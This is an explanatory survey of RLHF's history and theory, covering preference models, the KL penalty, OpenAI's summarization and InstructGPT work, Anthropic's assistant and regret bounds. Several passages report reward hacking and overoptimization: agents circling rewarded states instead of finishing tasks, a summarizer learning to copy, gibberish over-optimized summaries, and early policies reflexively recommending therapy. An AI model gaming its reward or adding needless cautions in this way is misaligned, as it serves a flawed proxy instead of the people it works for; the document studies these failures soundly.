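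This requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and a fitted model only comes close. If some loop has a positive total score, the agent can go around it forever instead of finishing the task. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, treating the learned scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75 runs.

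Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model works only if people understand the environment correctly. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a map will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. They will prefer clips in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the person knows the map will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its total reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow, which may be wrong. They prove that fitting both parts can recover the person's goal despite the mistaken belief.

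As evidence that people look ahead, they cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards favored behavior that usually comes before a high reward. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Christiano and colleagues offered it to explain why agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, and the program that produced those labels compared only the rewards inside the clips. The Enduro result is better evidence because people did reward progress toward overtaking in that game.

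Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, also dispute that the mistake is mostly harmless. In their example, an agent can earn a large reward only occasionally, and only by passing through a state where it loses 1 point per step. People value this state for what it leads to. If the reward model gives the state even a small positive reward, the agent may stay there forever and receive the worst possible true reward.

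The two sides reach different conclusions because they treat the starting state differently. Regret subtracts that state's value, so an agent gains nothing by approaching a goal, retreating and approaching again. In Marklund and colleagues' set-up, the learned reward of a state equals its full value, so the agent is rewarded for every step it spends in a promising position. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in Pong and Breakout. Their annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

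How people judge also depends on what they see and what researchers tell them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed people either each clip's summed reward or its regret, and their choices moved toward the measure they saw. Training people to use one of the two measures also shifted their choices within the same game. In a new game, only the summed-reward training still had an effect, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not in others. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which may have brought their judgments closer to summed reward than those of Knox and colleagues' participants.

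*SP3O* (2026) reports that most work on comparing segments still relies on summed reward, and proposes a model between the two. For language models, the choice has mattered less so far, because people usually compare complete answers to the same prompt and each answer counts as a single step. It matters more when people judge unfinished answers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret account to models that reason in steps, arguing that people judge an incomplete line of reasoning by where they expect it to lead.

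## Language models trained on comparisons, 2019–2020

In 2019 and 2020, two overlapping teams at OpenAI, both including Paul Christiano, applied the 2017 method to text. The labelers liked the first team's summaries, but the researchers did not. The second team kept most of the algorithm but changed how it collected judgments.

### From the best of four to pairs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. For two style tasks, the model continued passages from books, and labelers from Scale AI picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. For two summary tasks, they picked the best of four summaries of a news article or a Reddit post.

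The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices. Labelers then preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. For happiness, they also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model trained using an automatic classifier of positive product reviews. Labelers preferred summaries from a model trained on 60,000 choices to the original model's 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 91% for news articles.

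An earlier version of the project asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed. Asking labelers to choose between options avoided these problems, and showing four options at once let them read the passage once for several comparisons.

The reward model follows Luce's 1959 rule, where each option's strength is e to the power of its score. Four options with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of being picked. Training minimizes the average negative log probability of the picked option, although the paper prints the formula without its minus sign.

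Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers two summaries instead of four. With two options, Luce's rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss becomes the pairwise loss that later became usual for reward models. They give no reason for the switch in their description of the method. Choosing among four summaries can provide two bits of information, compared with one for choosing between two, but it also requires the labeler to weigh more strengths and weaknesses against each other.

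Neither paper cites Bradley and Terry. Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to learning to rank, a field in which programs learn from people's judgments or clicks how to order search results. They cite a 2002 paper on clicks by Thorsten Joachims, who published early work on dueling bandits in 2009. RLHF and dueling bandits therefore both draw on research on search engines. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper adopted the training of a scoring function from that research but left out the study of regret.

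### The KL penalty

The KL penalty came to RLHF from a project on computer-generated music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. In the melodies it composed, 63% of the notes belonged to an overlong run of the same note. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key. But these rules describe only part of what makes a tune pleasant, and a network rewarded only for following them lost what it had learned from the songs. Its notes became about as improbable under the original network as random ones. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for its KL divergence from the copy. The repetition almost vanished, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

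The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior policy. The music project used hand-written rules as rewards, not comparisons, so this part of RLHF did not come from dueling bandits or preference-based reinforcement learning. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied KL control to chatbots that learned from signals such as the mood of people's replies and the length of the conversation.

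Ziegler and colleagues cite both projects. Their policy maximizes the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training and ρ is the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. If β is 0.1 and the policy writes some answer 100 times as often as the reference policy does, that answer loses 0.46 points. An answer that the policy writes less often than the reference policy does gains points.

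Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps the policy from producing text that the reward model cannot score reliably. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked only on summaries, give the first two purposes.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended with very different divergences from the reference policy. For the style tasks, the 2019 team therefore set a target divergence of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for happiness and 6 for description, and automatically adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach it.

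The policy that maximizes the average modified reward has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leads to an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

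average of r under π − β KL(π‖ρ) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 0.5, A has a weight of 0.8 × e^0 = 0.8 and B has a weight of 0.2 × e^2 = 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives A a probability of 35% and B 65%. The average reward is then 0.65 and the divergence 0.47, so the objective is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41. Leaving the policy unchanged would give 0.20. Always choosing B would also give 0.20, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.80. At the optimum, both answers have the same modified reward, 0.41, so shifting probability from one to the other no longer helps. B's probability would be over 99.9% if β were 0.1, and 23% if β were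 5.

It doesn't matter here that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every answer's score multiplies all the weights by the same number, which cancels. The formula also relates each reward to a ratio of probabilities. Direct preference optimization later used this relation to train a policy without a separate reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues used a smaller model and a known reward to test how close training comes to the optimal policy. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After the usual two million training episodes, their policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

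A coding error showed that the penalty can keep a model's text natural even when the reward is wrong. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the penalty still worked, but the model sought the worst possible ratings. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

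### A summarizer that learned to copy

The 2019 summarizer mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It copied selectively, taking the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post began with a filler such as "hi" or "so".

Labelers preferred these copies to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. A copied sentence is easy to recognize and usually true, so labelers who wanted to work fast could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The reward model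 learned from their choices to favor copying, and the policy learned to copy. Even so, labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

Copying made the model's summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles, and found 26 and 29 accurate, respectively. A model trained only to imitate human summaries produced 8 and 19 accurate summaries. After further training on comparisons, that model copied much less than the first but still produced only 11 and 20 accurate summaries.

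### From online collection to batches

A reward model trained only on the original model's text may score the policy's later text inaccurately, as the 2017 experiments with early labels had suggested. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected most of their summary data online. They trained the reward model before policy training began and retrained it 19 times during policy training, scheduling three quarters of the additional labels for the first half. Labelers usually had to return labels within about 30 minutes.

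The online model's advantage over the offline model is less certain than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports that labelers preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the table of results gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The table is based on 1,024 posts, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points, and a different sample of posts is unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points. The higher figure may come from another training run, or it may be a mistake, since 71% is also the paper's figure for copying on Reddit posts. The table's figure is safer to use because the paper states how many posts and judges it is based on.

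Even the 64% figure could partly reflect luck in training. In the same table, a model trained with 30,000 labels beat one trained with 60,000 on Reddit posts, by 60% to 40%. The researchers attributed such results to noise and could not afford to repeat runs. For the style tasks, online and offline label collection worked equally well.

The drawbacks of online collection were clearer. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training stopped everything, and the team often had to switch back to offline training to debug one part. By the time Scale AI identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team concluded that it should collect a large batch of comparisons, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collect the next batch using text from the new policy.

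Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this, although they call it offline collection. They trained successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each set including the previous one. By their breakdown of the final dataset, about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and about 44% included a human-written one. The reward model was therefore trained on some of the text that a trained policy produces, but much less than with online collection. According to a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh feedback in rounds slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

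Neither team selected its comparisons by how informative they would be. In 2019, labelers chose among random samples from the original model or the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues noted that collecting labels in batches would suit active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples most worth labeling, and listed several ways to do it. Stiennon and colleagues do not report using any of them, and write that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Both teams thus dropped the query selection that Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues had developed, and that the 2017 method had kept in a cruder form, without testing it on language models.

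### Better judgments and larger models

The 2020 project used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and models built like OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The policy first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The other two steps of standard RLHF were training a reward model on the comparisons and optimizing the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

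The largest changes concerned the labelers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Before seeing a post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

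In 2019, a researcher and a labeler picked the same summary of a Reddit post 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. (The main text gives 46%, but the paper's detailed table lists that as the rate between two labelers.) In 2020, researchers and labelers agreed 77% of the time on a subset of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Agreement among the researchers themselves barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.46, so the improvement probably came from the labelers' training rather than an easier task.

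The new labelers also helped to show that the 2019 labelers had been wrong to favor copying on Reddit posts but at least partly right on news articles. The 2019 labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, whereas in 2020 such copying did poorly on Reddit posts. For news articles, however, the 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences. In 20 cases where this preference was especially strong, the researchers found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The news sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for readers who could see the headline.

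Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%. Labelers liked longer summaries and this model had learned to write them, so correcting for length lowered the rate to 65%. The model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained for that purpose, although it had not been trained on news summaries.

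These results do not show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labeling, and the team could not afford to put the same effort into collecting high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The imitation models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had already written.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly against the reward model. They trained policies against an earlier reward model with different values of β and asked labelers to compare the results with the human summaries. As the penalty weakened, labelers' preference for the policies' summaries first rose and then fell, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments. One over-optimized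 summary, of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

Small changes in β had large effects. At 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference policy, while the gymnastics-style failures came from samples at 250 nats. The team also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, its summaries were about as good as those of the trained policies but stayed closer to the reference policy, so distance alone doesn't determine quality. The divergence of best-of-N sampling is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.2 nats for N = 512.

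The reward model's errors suggest how a policy can exploit it. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it three quarters of the time. In about 42% of cases, the larger model also scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once.

Other kinds of reward besides learned reward models have this problem too. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human one, though quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rewards based on written grading criteria. In one run on medical questions, the score on the stricter measure peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while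 the score on the imperfect measure kept rising to 72%.

### More comparisons or a larger reward model

A better reward model should allow more optimization before quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model came close to the accuracy of a single person.

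In the older statistics of paired comparisons, estimating the scores more precisely required more or better-chosen comparisons. A reward model can also draw on what a larger language model has already learned about text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the true reward gained by optimizing a reward model grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, including when the policy follows the formula for π*. On that curve, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 12% less reward than going from 1,000 to 10,000, although it takes ten times as many new labels.

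## InstructGPT and Anthropic's first RLHF assistant (2022)

The 2020 project taught models a single task. Two years later, OpenAI used the same three steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model meant to handle any written request (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar assistant from Anthropic, the company that later released Claude. Both teams kept the Bradley–Terry loss but collected their comparisons differently.

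### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates partly on whether they ranked answers as the researchers did and whether they recognized sensitive text. Most of the prompts for the last two steps came from customers trying an earlier version of the model.

| Step | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
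| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

The researchers used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have predicted choices better, but its training was unstable and it would have required much more compute during the final reinforcement learning step. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, the researchers shifted them so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

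For the last step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. It maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z).

The first average is over the policy's answers y to customer prompts x, and includes the reward and the KL penalty from the earlier projects. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training data, so the objective is also higher when the policy still predicts ordinary text well. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

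The 2020 recipe did not include the second average. Without it, the largest model became worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on the reading test SQuAD, while the model trained without the extra term scored 52.0 and the one trained with it scored 69.9. On French-to-English translation, the three scores were 39.9, 26.6 and 36.8, so the term prevented only part of the loss. In tests on a smaller model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not prevent the losses and sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures changes in answers to customer prompts, which rarely resemble these tests.

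### What the contractors preferred

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of good answers, they still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

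The best-known result is that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The evidence is each model's win rate against a common opponent, a large model trained only on demonstrations. This supports the result only if the model with the higher win rate would also win a direct comparison, which is plausible but could be false if preferences are circular.

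The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training. The customers had written these prompts for InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could predict the choices of labelers it had not been trained on. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out groups, compared with 72.4% on new comparisons by labelers in the training groups. The reward model had therefore learned mostly preferences that the labelers shared, at least among people hired for the same job by the same firms.

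### Rankings split into pairs

Ranking several answers at once saves the labeler time, but the loss function takes pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The 33,000 rankings therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, not counting ties.

These pairs are not independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking implies that A is above C. Six separate comparisons among four answers have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle. If all four answers have equal scores, multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives each ranking a probability of 1/64, whereas the Plackett–Luce model gives the correct 1/24. The split loss then assigns 62.5% of the probability to outcomes that no labeler could have entered. It still pushes the scores toward the order in the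 ranking, and theorists later compared the two approaches.

Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, fitting its training data at the expense of new comparisons. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the network on the same text eight times. The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, so that the network scored each answer once and was updated once per batch. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. The team also divided the loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers would not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

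The training data omitted some information about labelers' preferences. The labeling screen encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the team dropped them from training, whereas Christiano and colleagues had counted each tie as half a vote for each answer. Rankings also can't record circular preferences, where a labeler would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons.

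### One prompt, one answer, one score

Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a bandit environment because each episode ends after one answer and one score. They therefore did not need much of the theory of preference-based reinforcement learning, including the work on credit assignment and on whether people judge by summed reward or regret.

PPO still treats an answer as a sequence of tokens. It applies the KL penalty to each token and uses a value network to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. But generating a token only adds it to the text. Calling the setup a bandit problem also doesn't mean the guarantees from dueling bandit research apply to it. Those guarantees are for learners that get their feedback directly from human judges, and InstructGPT's policy got its feedback from a reward model trained to predict human judgments.

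Conversations fit this setting less well, because each reply affects what the person writes next. Anthropic trained its policy to write one reply at the end of a conversation produced by other models. When crowdworkers held whole conversations with successive versions of the policy, the improvement was much smaller than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of the gap to the difference between these conversations and the ones used in training. They left training on whole conversations for later because it requires another model to play the human, so it is unclear whether that would have worked better.

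### Noise and real disagreement

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group of labelers who supplied no training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, although they had not taken the screening test.

A model with one score per answer can only treat disagreement as chance. Suppose every labeler thinks A is better than B but picks B by mistake 16% of the time. Two labelers will then agree about 73% of the time, just as they would if 84% of labelers always preferred A and the other 16% always preferred B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap, about 1.7, to both cases. Training the policy to write A suits everyone in the first case, but in the second it goes against the consistent preference of 16% of labelers.

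Asking labelers to judge the same comparison twice would separate mistakes from differences in taste, because only mistakes would make labelers contradict themselves. InstructGPT's data can't show which caused the disagreement, because only one contractor judged most comparisons, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

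The source of the disagreement also affects how to interpret the reward model's 72.4% accuracy. Labelers would agree about 73% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In the first case, a perfect predictor would be right 84% of the time, and the reward model would be more than 11 points short. In the second, a perfect predictor would be right about 73% of the time, and the reward model would be nearly perfect.

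Anthropic did not screen its crowdworkers for agreement, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Even so, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This could happen if some of the disagreement was noise that averages out over many labels, but the test used only about 320 comparisons, too few to establish such a small difference.

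The evidence for a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is firmer. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for each, and a reward model trained on only one set predicted the other much worse than chance. Noise alone can't explain this, since it only pulls accuracy toward 50%. Large reward models trained on both sets learned to predict both, presumably because the prompt usually shows which goal applies. OpenAI's labelers faced the same conflict, and their instructions put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

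### Anthropic's weekly updates

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from models trained only on demonstrations, whereas Anthropic deliberately gathered comparisons of better and better answers. Its crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at every turn. They first made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons using a model without RLHF. Another 52,000 came from a model that usually generated 16 replies and showed the one an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from RLHF policies, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks.

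Bai and colleagues made these updates because reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. Each time, the team collected comparisons of the latest policies' replies, mixed them with the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They call this "online" training, though they still collected data in batches, only more frequently. They used several versions of the policy at once because RLHF makes each one's answers less varied.

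To test whether fresh data helped, Anthropic trained two policies on the same number of helpfulness comparisons. One used about 44,000 from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence for collecting comparisons during training than the 2019 project had, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data came from the best-of-16 stage. The crowdworkers' judgment had probably also improved during the project.

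The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly for the first stage, 70% for the second and 67% for the third. Good answers are harder to tell apart, but comparisons between answers of similar quality are also the most informative.

The harmlessness data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, because crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more* harmful reply, which then became part of the conversation. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have people choose the better reply. For its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained the initial assistant on human comparisons for helpfulness alone.

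### Calibration and the square root of KL

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Bai and colleagues tested this by grouping new comparisons by the gap between the two answers' scores. The reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

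Calibration matters because the policy trains on these scores, but even a calibrated score isn't necessarily the right reward. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly. They did so for simplicity, following earlier projects, and suggest that penalizing bad answers more heavily might work better.

Anthropic's researchers also looked for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. In one experiment, the two models' scores for the policy agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. With larger reward models, the scores agreed for longer. The method can miss errors that both halves share.

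During much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the starting policy. That policy does not maximize the reward, so a change in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to δ. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². The reward gain is therefore proportional to √KL.

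For example, suppose a policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and B scores one point more. Raising B's share to 25% adds 0.05 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.0074. Raising it to 30% instead doubles the gain to 0.10 but almost quadruples the divergence, to 0.028.

The rule roughly predicts how far a policy must move to reach a given reward model score, though that score can keep rising after people stop seeing an improvement. Bai and colleagues also guess that a departure from the rule might show when training teaches new abilities instead of selecting among existing ones.

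The two teams disagreed about the KL penalty. Anthropic used a multiplier of 0.001, so a divergence below 100 reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. OpenAI got poor results with no penalty and its best results with a multiplier of 0.01 to 0.02. Reward model size may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's largest had 52 billion parameters.

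### Bounds, sample sizes and tests of fit

Neither paper gives a regret bound, a sample-size calculation or a formal test of the Bradley–Terry model's fit. InstructGPT cites neither Bradley and Terry's paper nor any work on dueling bandits.

The closest thing to a sample-size calculation is Anthropic's formula for the accuracy of a reward model trained on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 ln(D/80,000),

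where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point, much as in the 2020 summary project, and adding 3 points takes about 7.4 times as many. A developer could use this to plan a budget. But the formula is a curve drawn through past results, with no stated probability that a given number of comparisons will be enough, and the same team found a quite different pattern when it trained reward models on the 2020 summary data.

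Calibration is the closest thing to a test of fit, but it only checks averages. If a reward model predicts 73% for two pairs whose true rates are 50% and 96%, it is calibrated but wrong about both. Calibration also doesn't show whether score gaps add up, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, the model predicts that people prefer A to C 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expected the true figure to be lower. Testing this would require many judgments of all three pairs for the same prompt. InstructGPT's rankings could not provide them, because usually only one contractor ranked each set of responses, and a ranking that puts A above B and B above C automatically puts A above C.

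## Guarantees proved for RLHF after it was in use

Christiano and colleagues trained robots on comparisons in 2017 without a proof that the method would find a good policy. The first regret bound for preference-based reinforcement learning followed in 2019, and most theorems about RLHF for language models appeared after the release of ChatGPT.

### Regret for trajectory comparisons

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that first bound in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent doesn't know how its actions change the state or what the person values, so it keeps a probability distribution over both. In each round it draws two guesses from the distribution, each covering both unknowns, works out the best policy for each guess, runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory is better. While the distribution is wide, the guesses differ,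 so the agent explores. As the distribution narrows, both policies converge on the optimal one.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states S and actions A, and a trajectory utility that is the sum of the utilities of its steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory over another rises linearly, not logistically, with the gap in utility. The expected regret over T steps then grows at a rate of S√(2AT ln A), though this bound holds only in the long run, once the agent has learned how its environment behaves. For one of the test problems, with six states and two actions, the rate is about 10√T. The proof uses the ratio of each round's squared regret to the information that the round yields about the optimal policy. If this ratio stays below a fixed limit, the agent cannot keep incurring regret without learning about that policy, and it has only a finite amount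 to learn. In simulations, the algorithm also did well with judges who followed the logistic curve, a case that the theorem does not cover.

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) proved bounds for the logistic curve that hold after any number of rounds. They assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as the peak toxicity of a cancer treatment. The best action may then depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are enormously many possible policies. Pacchiano and colleagues showed that a much smaller set of representatives approximates all the policies that could be optimal, and they used maximum likelihood to find the weights that remain plausible. If the learner knows how actions change the state, its regret over T rounds is Õ(SHd√T), where H is the length of a trajectory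 and Õ(·) omits logarithmic factors. If it does not, the bound is Õ((√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)).

All these bounds grow with the number of states. When a language model writes word by word, every unfinished text is a separate state, so there are too many states for the bounds to give a useful guarantee.

### From a fitted reward model to a good policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, avoided this problem by treating a complete answer as a single action, as InstructGPT does. They assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a pretrained model's last hidden layer. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the weights fitted by maximum likelihood is then at most about

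C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest score gap the model allows. The likelihood falls away from its peak at least as fast as γ dictates, so weights far from the true ones would fit the data noticeably worse. But the bound measures error only in directions that the data cover. If the compared answers never differ in some feature, its weight can be off by any amount.

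A reward model with a small error of this kind can still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the data contain. In a simpler example, A is the best answer, C is one point worse, and the data contain thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between A and C. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, and the policy picks C and loses a point. The expected loss is therefore 0.27 points, and collecting more comparisons of A and B does not reduce it.

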